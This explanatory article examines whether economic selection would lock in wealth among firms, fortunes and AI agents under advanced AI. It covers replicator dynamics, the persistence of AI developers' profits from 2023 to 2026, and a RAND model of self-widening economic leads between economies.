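# Long-run economic selection among firms and agents driven by advanced AI

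## What economic selection means, and why AI raises the question

Economic selection is the change in shares of an economy that occurs when some holders grow faster than others. Owners who reinvest most of their income slowly gain share from owners who spend it, and firms with low costs gain share from firms with high costs. Economists have compared this process with Darwinian evolution since at least the 1950s, mostly to explain which kinds of firm survive. The comparison could also apply to the question of whether, if machines come to do most of the work in an economy, the people and companies that own the machines in the first years would keep their share for centuries.

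History suggests that the distribution of wealth does not stay fixed. Knowing exactly who owned what a thousand years ago would tell you very little about who owns what today. Wars, confiscations and heirs who spent their inheritance explain some of this. But probably a large part of the reason is that people were the most productive resource in every past economy, and no owner could control for long what the next generation would do. Whoever pays for a machine, by contrast, normally owns it and what it makes, including more machines. Whether this difference is large enough to freeze the distribution of wealth is an open question, and the answer depends on whether one is counting companies, fortunes or AI systems.

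### Firms, fortunes and agents

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ from one another (variation). The differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction (in an economy, differential growth). And offspring must resemble their parents in how well they do (heredity). Lewontin noted that inheritance can be cultural rather than genetic, and that anything from a molecule to a species may evolve if it meets the conditions. Selection does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in a flask with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Similarly, a family whose wealth grows by 3% a year in an economy growing by 10% gets richer every year, but its share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

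The *unit of selection* is the thing whose share grows or shrinks. Firms, fortunes and AI agents can each be one, but they meet the conditions for selection in different ways.

Firms vary in their costs, products and routines, and profitable firms can expand while loss-makers shrink or close. Heredity is harder to apply to firms because they have no offspring, but a firm keeps its habits from one year to the next, and rivals copy whatever seems to work. The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, matched imitation to genetic heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. Because firms imitate each other, a good practice can spread through a whole industry without the firm that invented it gaining any market share.

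A fortune is the wealth of one owner or one line of owners, whichever companies it is invested in. Fortunes vary in how much risk their owners take and how much of the income they reinvest. A fortune that earns 5% a year grows at 4% if its owner spends a fifth of the income, and at 1% if the owner spends four fifths. Heredity here means that the habit of saving lasts, through like-minded heirs, a family trust or a foundation's charter. Often the habit doesn't last. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell writes that periodic splurges have been an important limit on how long family fortunes survive. He expects rich families to put more effort into restricting their heirs' choices.

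An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks with some independence. Agents vary in their underlying model, instructions and tools. An agent grows when more copies of it run or when it gets more computing power. Heredity can be close to perfect because software can be copied exactly. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that deliberately created the three conditions. Twenty agents solved arithmetic problems for play money and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a language model before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was an altered copy of one used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

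AI systems are less certain to meet the three conditions outside the laboratory. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that they will come to meet all three. But the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, points out that an AI that designs its own successor may produce one that has little in common with it, which would weaken heredity. Harris also notes that humans still decide which systems get computing power, and as long as they do, they set the growth rates.

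Selection can favor one kind of unit without favoring the others. If every bank adopted the same trading agent, that type of agent would spread throughout banking without any bank gaining a customer. An investor with shares in every AI developer has little reason to care which developer wins. Selection on two units can even work in opposite directions. In Lewontin's example, a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* has an abnormal particle in its cells that suppresses the normal kind and multiplies in its place, yet cells that contain only the abnormal kind die. A cheap AI agent that spread quickly and ruined the firms using it would be a similar case.

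### How fast shares change

Write *w* for a holder's share of the total, *g* for that holder's growth rate, and *ḡ* for the average growth rate, in which each holder counts in proportion to its share. Then

dw/dt = w(g − ḡ)

Biologists call this share equation the replicator equation, and the mathematician John Baez (2021) derives it in a few lines in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. A holder's share, w, is their wealth divided by everybody's wealth. The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of its numerator minus that of its denominator, so the share grows at a rate of g − ḡ. Multiplying this rate by w gives the change in the share. For example, if a holder has 10% of an economy and their wealth grows at 5% a year while the average is 3%, they gain 0.2 percentage points of the economy in a year.

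Suppose a holder with 1% of the total grows 2 percentage points faster than everyone else each year. The holder is part of the average and pulls it up, so if *s* is the gap between the holder and the rest, the gap between the holder and the average is only s(1 − w). The share equation becomes dw/dt = sw(1 − w), the form that *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) gives for two competing types. Under this equation, the ratio of the holder's wealth to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows at the steady rate s. To own half of everything, the holder needs a ratio of 1 to 1, a 99-fold increase, which takes ln 99 / 0.02, or about 230 years.

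| Share reached, starting from 1% | Years with a gap of 2 points | Years with a gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 12 |
| 50% | 230 | 23 |
| 90% | 340 | 34 |
| 99% | 460 | 46 |

The climb from 1% to 10% takes more than half of the 230 years. An edge that lasts 230 years has to survive perhaps eight generations of heirs and any wars in that time, which partly explains why a few patient families don't already own most of the world through steady compounding. The right-hand column shows the result if all growth rates are ten times higher. Half the economy then changes hands in 23 years, within one person's career.

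It matters that the gap between growth rates is also ten times larger. If AI added 20 points to everybody's growth, the answer would still be 230 years. But there is reason to expect the gap to widen in proportion to growth, at least for fortunes. Suppose one owner reinvests 80% of income and another 40%. With a return of 5%, their fortunes grow at 4% and 2%. With a return of 50%, they grow at 40% and 20%, so the gap widens from 2 points to 20 even though neither owner has changed their habits.

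What happens to the average? The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher gave the classic answer in 1930, for what he called the fitness of organisms. In economic terms, if every holder's own growth rate stays fixed, average growth rises at a rate equal to the variance in growth rates:

dḡ/dt = Var(g)

Fast growers count for more in the average each year, so average growth rises, and it rises faster when growth rates differ more. In the example with a gap of 2 points, it rises by 0.01 percentage points a year when the two sides are equal in size, and by far less near the beginning and the end. Selection stops once the fast grower owns nearly everything, because almost no variance is left. *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (J. S. Metcalfe, 1994) applies the principle to populations of competing firms. *The signs of change in economic evolution*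 (Andersen and Holm, 2014) describes variance as a fuel that runs out unless innovation supplies more.

Fisher's result gives the full change in average growth only in special cases, such as when growth rates are constant. Baez shows that the full change otherwise has a second part, which comes from changes in the growth rates themselves. For example, when an investment strategy earns less the more money follows it, money can flow into the strategy and change the shares without raising average growth. In Harris's model, a line of AIs in which each designs one successor can have any sequence of fitness values, even one that declines to zero.

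For firms, the second part is often the larger one. Andersen and Holm report that in productivity studies, selection often accounts for a fairly small share of the total change, and that learning and innovation inside firms are important for the rest. They suspect this is partly because the studies count whole firms, when selection may act on particular routines. Even so, the share equation alone is a poor guide to how an industry improves.

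### Selection that nobody plans

Alchian's article is the usual starting point for applying these ideas to markets. It criticised the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Alchian argued that profit maximisation can't guide a manager's decisions under uncertainty, because every action has a range of possible results and nobody can know beforehand which action will be most profitable. Markets still keep the firms that actually make a profit and eliminate those that lose money, whatever anyone intended.

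In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be tomorrow. No traveller planned anything, although people might later call the survivors wise. Selection is also relative, because a firm has to do better than its actual competitors, and a weak firm can win if the others are weaker. Pilgrim and colleagues built the travellers' ignorance into their artificial market by never telling the agents how payment worked or giving them feedback on their results.

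Alchian also took luck seriously. In an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. By Alchian's account, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years and, if heirs take over the games, about a dozen are still playing after a thousand. So the survival of a company or fortune for a century is weak evidence of skill unless one knows how many started out.

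In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion than Alchian, who had claimed only that markets choose the best of what firms have actually tried. Friedman argued that a business will prosper and expand if its behaviour matches what a well-informed maximiser of returns would do, even if only through habit or chance, and will otherwise tend to lose resources. He concluded that economists may predict what firms do *as if* the firms maximised their expected returns, much as one could predict an expert billiard player's shots from equations the player has never seen. This inference requires that some firms try something close to the best possible behaviour, and economists have been testing it ever since.

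### Why AI could change the answer

Economists divide an economy's income between labour and capital, which is everything productive besides labour, such as scissors, factories and data centres. The *capital share* is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. If a barber shop takes in $100 after paying for supplies and pays $70 in wages, its capital share is 30%. Trammell puts the historical range for rich countries at 20 to 40%.

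In the United States, labour's share of nonfarm business income fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026, according to Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a further fall to 52.8% in the following quarter, which leaves about 47% for capital. Most of the decline came before 2010, so recent AI can't be the main cause.

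The capital share matters because it determines how much a concentration of wealth affects incomes. Whether the share rises or falls as capital accumulates depends on how well capital can replace workers. In an economy with an income of 100, capital might earn 30, a 10% return on a stock of 300. If the stock doubles but capital still needs workers to be useful, the return might drop to 4%. Total income rises to about 120, but capital now earns only 24, so its share falls to 20%. Labour and capital are then *gross complements*. Trammell's example is that a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. If the return instead drops only to 9%, capital earns 54 out of about 128 and its share rises to 42%. Labour and capital are then *gross substitutes*, as they would be if the new machines were robots able to do the workers' jobs.

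Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that capital and labour have long been substitutes. Trammell takes the more standard view that they have been complements, and the evidence for this looks good. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy, and among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. If this is right, then when the rich saved more in the past, they pushed down the return on their own wealth and pushed up other people's wages, which slowed the growth of inequality.

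AI could stop the need for labour from limiting output, but only if automation goes far enough. As long as some important work still needs people, cheap AI makes that work scarcer relative to everything else, and labour's share of income could even rise. The case that worries Trammell is *full automation*, in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work and might earn a lot. Human musicians could still give concerts, provided that audiences find machine-made music similar enough that they don't shift their spending towards human music as machine-made music gets cheaper. But labour would no longer limit output, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, and differences in how fast fortunes grow would lead directly to differences in income.

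A firm that is ahead of its rivals earns *rent*, meaning profit above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. Suppose an AI developer has the only model that can do a certain job. It charges $10 each time, and its costs are $4, including a normal return to its investors. The other $6 is rent. The rent lasts until a second developer can do the same job and the two start cutting prices. Most of the $6 then goes to customers.

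## Do the firms that lead in AI keep their profits?

In most industries, rivals have caught up with the leading firm fairly soon and customers have received nearly all of the gain, although a minority of firms have kept unusually high profits for decades. The leading AI developers have so far had fast-growing revenue, short technical leads and hardly any profit. This record is limited evidence about who will be rich later, because a firm's owners can keep their money even if the firm loses its lead.

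### A lead, a profit and a fortune

A firm whose product is better than anyone else's profits from this technical lead only if customers will pay more for the product than it costs to develop and supply. A close second that sells at cost can prevent this. A firm whose product has fallen behind may still stay profitable for years if its customers find it troublesome to switch.

A firm's owners can stay rich after its lead and its profits are gone. Suppose an AI developer earns $10 billion of rent a year for three years, and then rivals catch up and the rent falls to nothing. If the owners invest the $30 billion in land, power stations and shares in other companies at a return of 5% after inflation, they can spend $1.5 billion a year indefinitely without reducing the real value of their investment. An economist who studied only the firm would see its advantage vanish after three years and miss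 the owners' permanent fortune. Owners can also be paid before the rent arrives, because the price of a share includes the profits that buyers expect. If a founder sells early and a rival later eliminates those profits, the buyer bears the loss.

The accounts of the AI developer Anthropic show how far a firm's results and its investors' wealth can diverge. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed a loss of about $80 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the company had to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares, because it had become more valuable. Most of this paper loss was a gain for the noteholders. The company's cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

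### What makes a lead last, and what ends it

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) reviewed the research on entering a market early. It traced the pioneer's advantages to technology that it learns or patents first, scarce assets that it buys before others want them, and customers who dislike switching. But late entrants can copy what worked, wait until it is clear what customers want, and exploit a change in technology that the pioneer is slow to follow.

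*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines these forces in the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The strongest force towards concentration is probably scale, because training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover it, while one with 10 million needs $100. As training gets more expensive, a market of a given size has room for fewer developers. If customers will pay $10 billion in total above running costs, ten developers can each recover $1 billion, but only two can recover $5 billion.

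But the market also grows, and Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. Both have since risen enormously. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so these figures overstate the growth in the fixed cost an entrant would face.

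Learning from users seems to be a weaker force. A ChatGPT user gains little directly from other users, unlike someone on a social network, which gets more useful when friends join. Users' conversations can supply training data, although Korinek and Vipra say that this isn't the main source of improvement. They also cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind, if each extra batch of data improves a model less than the one before. The same number of new conversations would then improve the follower's model more than the leader's. A better model may also help its developer build the next one. Researchers at RAND have modelled this kind of feedback, which could in principle keep widening a lead.

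Switching costs are harder to judge. An investor-research note, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), estimates that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to twelve months and argues that switching costs last longer, because business customers have built Anthropic's coding tool into the systems that test and release their software. At that half-life, a technical lead would shrink to between an eighth and a sixty-fourth of its size in three years, and keeping profits would depend almost entirely on switching costs. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Flat subscription fees discourage people from using several providers, as Korinek and Vipra point out, but payment by use does not.

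Imitation usually ends a lead. In a study of 48 product innovations published in 1981, Edwin Mansfield and colleagues found that copying a product cost about 65% as much as developing it, on average, and that rivals copied 60% of the successful patented innovations within four years. Staff also take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's main rival. Korinek and Vipra note that new developers often have to pay a premium to hire people away from the leaders. This is a barrier to entry, but a developer with enough money can overcome it. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three highest-ranked models.

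### Whether leaders have more or less reason to innovate

A leader's profits could pay for the research that keeps it ahead. But two well-known arguments in economics lead to opposite conclusions about whether the leader would want to do that research.

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces the monopolist's existing profits. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year and an improved product would earn 130. The monopolist gains 30 by inventing it, while an outsider who invents it and takes over the whole market gains 130.

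Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982, in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, that the monopolist may not have the option of carrying on as before. Suppose somebody is going to patent the improved product. If an outsider gets the patent, the two firms will compete, and the monopolist will earn 40 and the outsider 50. The patent is then worth only 50 to the outsider, but it is worth 90 to the monopolist, which would earn 130 with it and 40 without it. So the monopolist will outbid the outsider, even if it never uses the patent. The same reasoning applies whenever a single firm can earn more than two competing firms combined.

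The arguments differ mainly in what happens if the leader does nothing. In Arrow's example it still earns 100, while in Gilbert and Newbery's it drops to 40. Uncertainty matters too. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the leader invests less than its challengers when nobody knows how soon research will succeed and success would make the old product obsolete. The leader keeps earning 100 until the discovery is made, so it has less reason to hurry.

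AI seems to have examples of both. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but a young company, OpenAI, used it to build the first hugely popular chatbot. This fits Arrow's argument, since Google had a search business to protect, although Korinek and Vipra say only that the rise of language models took Google by surprise. Once the threat was clear, Google spent heavily to catch up, as Gilbert and Newbery would expect. By June 2026 it was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

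Buying off every challenger looks much harder in AI than in the patent example, because there is no single patent to buy. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with other start-ups. These deals look like pre-emption, but Korinek and Vipra suspect that the rising cost of competing played an important part in them. A challenger with no AI profits to lose can also do a lot of damage to other firms' profits. Meta, for example, could afford to let anyone download and run its Llama models for free because it makes its money from advertising.

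### How long profits have lasted in other industries

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He used data on productivity, prices and profits to estimate how much of the gains from higher productivity innovators kept as profit and how much competition passed on through lower prices relative to wages.

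This estimate is based on two numbers. Innovators got about 7% of the value at first, and Nordhaus judged that their extra profits then shrank by around 20% a year. If an innovation is worth 100 a year to society forever, the innovator earns 7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. At a discount rate of 9% a year, the innovation is worth about 1,110 today and the innovator's profits about 24, or 2.2% of the total.

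The 2.2% figure is an average over a whole economy, including many improvements that no firm could have charged for, so a particular AI developer might do far better. Even 2.2% would come to $220 billion a year if AI added $10 trillion a year to the value of what the world produces.

Averages also hide the firms that do unusually well. Dennis Mueller looked for these in *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), which followed 583 large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972. Mueller's method splits the gap between a firm's rate of profit and the average into a temporary part, which decays, and a permanent part, which does not:

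π(t) − π\* = λ[π(t − 1) − π\*]

Here π(t) is the firm's profit rate in year t relative to the average, π\* is the level it eventually settles at, and λ is the fraction of the temporary part left after a year. Suppose a firm starts 11 points above average, with a permanent advantage of 3 points and a λ of one half. The temporary 8 points fall to 4, then 2, then 1, so after three years the firm is 4 points above average, and it stays close to 3 from then on. If competition eventually removed all extra profit, π\* would be zero for every firm.

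Mueller found that most of a typical firm's extra profit disappeared quickly, and the national studies collected in Mueller's 1990 book mostly put λ at about a half or less. But some firms settled well above the average, especially those with large market shares and distinctive products. The sample excluded firms that had failed or been bought by 1972, which probably makes profits look more durable than they were.

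The same problem distorted early research on pioneers. Studies that surveyed existing firms found that pioneers held around 30% of their markets on average. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used records from the time for 50 product categories to include pioneers that had since disappeared. *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) reported that 47% of pioneers had failed and that the average pioneer's market share was about 10%. The later market leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. If AI is like these markets, being first is worth much less than being early and good at growing.

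### The AI market from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI pioneered selling large language models. Its GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023. At the end of that year, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together received 69% of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers, the top model had only about a 58% chance of beating the fourth-ranked model.

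Prices were low. Korinek and Vipra described the market as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. A developer selling at that price recovers none of its training costs.

OpenAI still had by far the most users and revenue in 2024, but that lead has gone too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion in May 2026, and that the company seemed to have overtaken OpenAI. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The Next Web put OpenAI's revenue for the quarter at about $10 billion. The true gap may be smaller, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI doesn't, according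 to an October report by Axios.

The fastest-growing developer has also changed within the year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, when, by Mowshowitz's account, its models had slipped relative to OpenAI's. OpenAI's revenue then stalled. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that it was about $50 billion on an annualised basis at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations. Meanwhile, a new Google model was taking market share. By the share equation, a firm with no growth in a growing market loses share at the rate the market grows, so even a few flat months can reduce its share considerably.

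Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes much money from its position. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Nolan reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. But Nolan also reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next, and that computing power bought at short notice cost much more than computing power under long contracts.

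Spending on computing suggests that some of the rent from AI goes to the suppliers of chips and data centres. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, while its customers were competing with one another on price. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. This could secure a scarce asset before rivals get it, in the way Lieberman and Montgomery described, or become a very heavy fixed cost if revenue disappoints.

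### Falling prices and open models

The price of a given AI capability has fallen very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise an Epoch AI study of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

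Such estimates vary widely with the method and the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one earlier study that found declines of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, and another that found declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a second. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to useful work, which may need repeated attempts and human checking.

The timing of the price decline is better evidence about rent than its average speed. Prices fall by 66% a quarter just after the first model reaches a given level of performance, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may be able to charge a premium for a new capability, but only briefly. At the initial rate, a $10 job would cost $3.40 after one quarter, so a developer whose costs stayed at $4 would lose money on it.

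A developer's costs also change, however, and its rent depends on the gap between price and cost. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading developers' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. If price and cost both fall by 66%, the developer keeps the same margin on each dollar of sales. But investors may be paying for part of the decline in prices, as Nils Lehr objected in a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article. If so, some prices would have to rise once the investors wanted their money back.

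Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a premium can last even when the leading developers don't undercut one another. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. Larger open models can be even closer. So a developer that stopped improving would soon be charging for something its customers could get for the price of the electricity and hardware. To keep earning a premium on its newest model, a developer has to keep paying for research, and the premium is rent only if it exceeds that cost.

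### What four years of data can show

A large early lead in AI did not keep OpenAI ahead in sales. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and at first had the best model, the best-known product and most of the revenue, but a rival founded by its former staff overtook it in sales in less than four years.

The AI developers' record is too short to estimate anything like Mueller's permanent component, which was based on 23 years of profits, and they have barely had profits to measure. Their losses don't show that the market will stay competitive, because a market heading for monopoly can look the same in its fourth year as one that will always be competitive. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms had a similar early history, with a pioneer, a rush of rivals and years of heavy losses. Eventually most of the rivals gave up, and the one or few firms that remained began to earn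 monopoly rents.

Customer behaviour and profit margins would help to distinguish costly switching from a market that is tipping towards a monopoly. If switching is costly, customers should stay with a developer when its models are temporarily worse. Anthropic's 47% growth in a quarter when its models had slipped is weak evidence of this, because almost every developer can grow when demand is rising so fast. If the market is tipping towards a monopoly, the survivors' margins should widen as others leave. New competitors are still arriving, and Amazon released its first open model in December 2026.

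Investors are betting that large profits will come. Anthropic sold shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by early December they traded 45% above the offer price. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, which at its adjusted operating margin of 15% gives an adjusted operating profit of about $10 billion a year. Buyers at the offering therefore paid roughly 150 times that profit. If competition keeps margins thin, they may lose much of what they paid, while early investors who sell at these prices will keep gains based on rents that the company never earned.

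## When an early lead widens by itself

A lead in AI could widen by itself. The developer with the best model gets the most customers, learns from how they use it, spends the revenue on chips and trains a better model. If each round adds more to the lead than rivals take back by copying, the lead keeps growing.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models this situation. It defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a lead that feedback keeps widening until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in the time that matters. This differs from a first-mover advantage, which is only temporary. It also differs from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for world domination, because a much richer country may still be unable to control the others.

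### A leader, a follower and the gaps between them

Sytsma's model has two economies, a leader and a follower. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is at raising productivity. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader uses AI in production. The hardware gap, h, is how much more computing capacity the leader has, and the capital gap, k, is how much more it has in factories, buildings and other productive assets.

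All the gaps are logarithms of ratios. A gap of zero means that the two sides are equal, a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and a gap of 1.39 means that it has four times as much. Doubling a gap therefore squares the ratio. The gap in income per person, y, depends on the others:

y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z)

The weights are roughly the usual shares of capital and labour in income, except that labour here includes AI, which Sytsma assumes can replace people in every task. After the leader's head start has faded, the technology gap changes at the rate

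dx/dt = ax + βz

The self-feedback, a, is the gap's effect on its own growth. It is negative if the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, and positive if better AI helps the leader build better AI quickly enough. The other term is learning by doing, in which wide use produces data and experience that improve the technology. The strength of this effect is β.

Deployment changes at the rate

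dz/dt = ρx + bz − τ·max(z − h, 0)

Better AI is worth using in more places, and ρ is the strength of that effect. The self-feedback b is always negative, because the leader runs out of new uses and the follower catches up. The last term matters only when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, and it then reduces deployment with strength τ.

Hardware changes at the rate

dh/dt = μy + ch

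A richer economy can buy more chips, data centres and power stations, and μ measures the strength of this effect. The self-feedback c is negative because the follower builds too.

Sytsma models both fast and slow capital adjustment. In the fast case, investors immediately put more capital where productivity is higher, and the income gap becomes x + z if borrowing costs are equal. In the slow case, the capital gap moves 7 to 12% of the way towards the income gap each year. Slow adjustment delays a widening lead but can't stop it while hardware is plentiful, because capital doesn't appear in the equations for x and z. Both economies save the same fraction of their income, so differences in patience don't affect the result.

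These equations describe blocs of countries, and only some of them apply to firms. A firm can learn from its users and reinvest its revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that "output" in a similar model can stand for the revenue of one AI firm, which buys more chips as it grows. But investors can pay for a follower's chips before it has much revenue, as they did for xAI, so its hardware depends less on its income.

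Gaps between firms probably also close faster, since staff can change employers more easily than countries. In Sytsma's runs, the technology gap decays at a rate of at most 30% a year, a half-life of at least 2.3 years. PitchBook estimated leads on AI benchmarks at six to twelve months, which already includes any help the leaders got from feedback.

### The conditions for a widening lead

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that both the technology gap and the deployment gap tend to close, each at a rate of 0.2 a year. Now hold the technology gap at 1. Deployment settles where the push from better technology, ρ, equals the deployment gap's own decay, so the deployment gap is ρ/0.2. A deployment gap of this size adds βρ/0.2 to the technology gap each year, while decay takes away 0.2. The lead widens if the addition is larger, or in general if

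βρ > ab

An early lead widens by itself when the rate at which deployment improves quality, times the rate at which quality increases deployment, exceeds the product of the two decay rates. With decay rates of 0.2 a year each, that product is 0.04. If both feedback rates are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and gaps in quality and deployment that start out equal grow by 0.3 − 0.2, or 10% a year, doubling about every 7 years. If both feedback rates are 0.1, their product is only 0.01, and the gaps halve about every 7 years.

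The table shows what this means for a leader that starts with twice the follower's income, if capital adjusts fast.

| Years | Income ratio, feedbacks of 0.3 | Income ratio, feedbacks of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6.9 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 13.9 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 20.8 | 256 | 1.1 |

No AI has to design its own successor for this to happen. Sytsma calls the loop a development flywheel.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy only as much AI as its chips can run, and the loop goes through income instead. Better technology raises income, income buys hardware, hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology. With fast capital, the lead then widens if

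βμ > a(c + μ)

Suppose again that the technology and hardware gaps decay at 0.2 a year, and that learning, β, is 0.3. If reinvestment, μ, is 0.05, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.03, so the lead shrinks. If μ is 0.1, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead widens slowly, doubling about every 23 years. So a chip shortage holds the leader back but may still protect it, because the follower can't afford to catch up.

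In Sytsma's calibration, a μ of 0.1 corresponds to putting about 10% of GDP into AI infrastructure every year, which is spending on a wartime scale. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4% of GDP.

### What happened in 4,000 runs

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters picked at random from wide ranges and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gap tended to close in about 21% of the runs. In 2,024 runs, or about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to do this. In the remaining runs the gap was widening but still small after 20 years, when the leader was about 30% richer on average.

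The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect. With fast capital, 46% of runs reached a 100-fold gap after a three-month head start, and 62% did after a two-year one.

Technology had positive self-feedback in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Hardware reinvestment drove another 80 runs, and the flywheel alone drove only two. The flywheel is rare because growing deployment soon uses up the spare hardware. The feedback condition is easy to meet in Sytsma's ranges, because at their midpoints βρ is 0.25, while the product of the decay rates is about 0.03 when the technology gap tends to close. Runs with self-reinforcing technology also reached a 100-fold gap sooner, in a median of about 10 years compared with about 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's short summary, *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

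Sytsma then tested strategies a follower could use once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" cuts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Response | Strength | 100-fold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap avoided, other runs |
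|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 1% | 19% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs. The low numbers for self-reinforcing technology are partly due to how Sytsma defined the policies. Strong denial lowers the self-feedback by 0.06, so it can't make a self-feedback of 0.3 negative, however early it starts. A harsher policy would do better in the model, though such a policy may not exist in reality.

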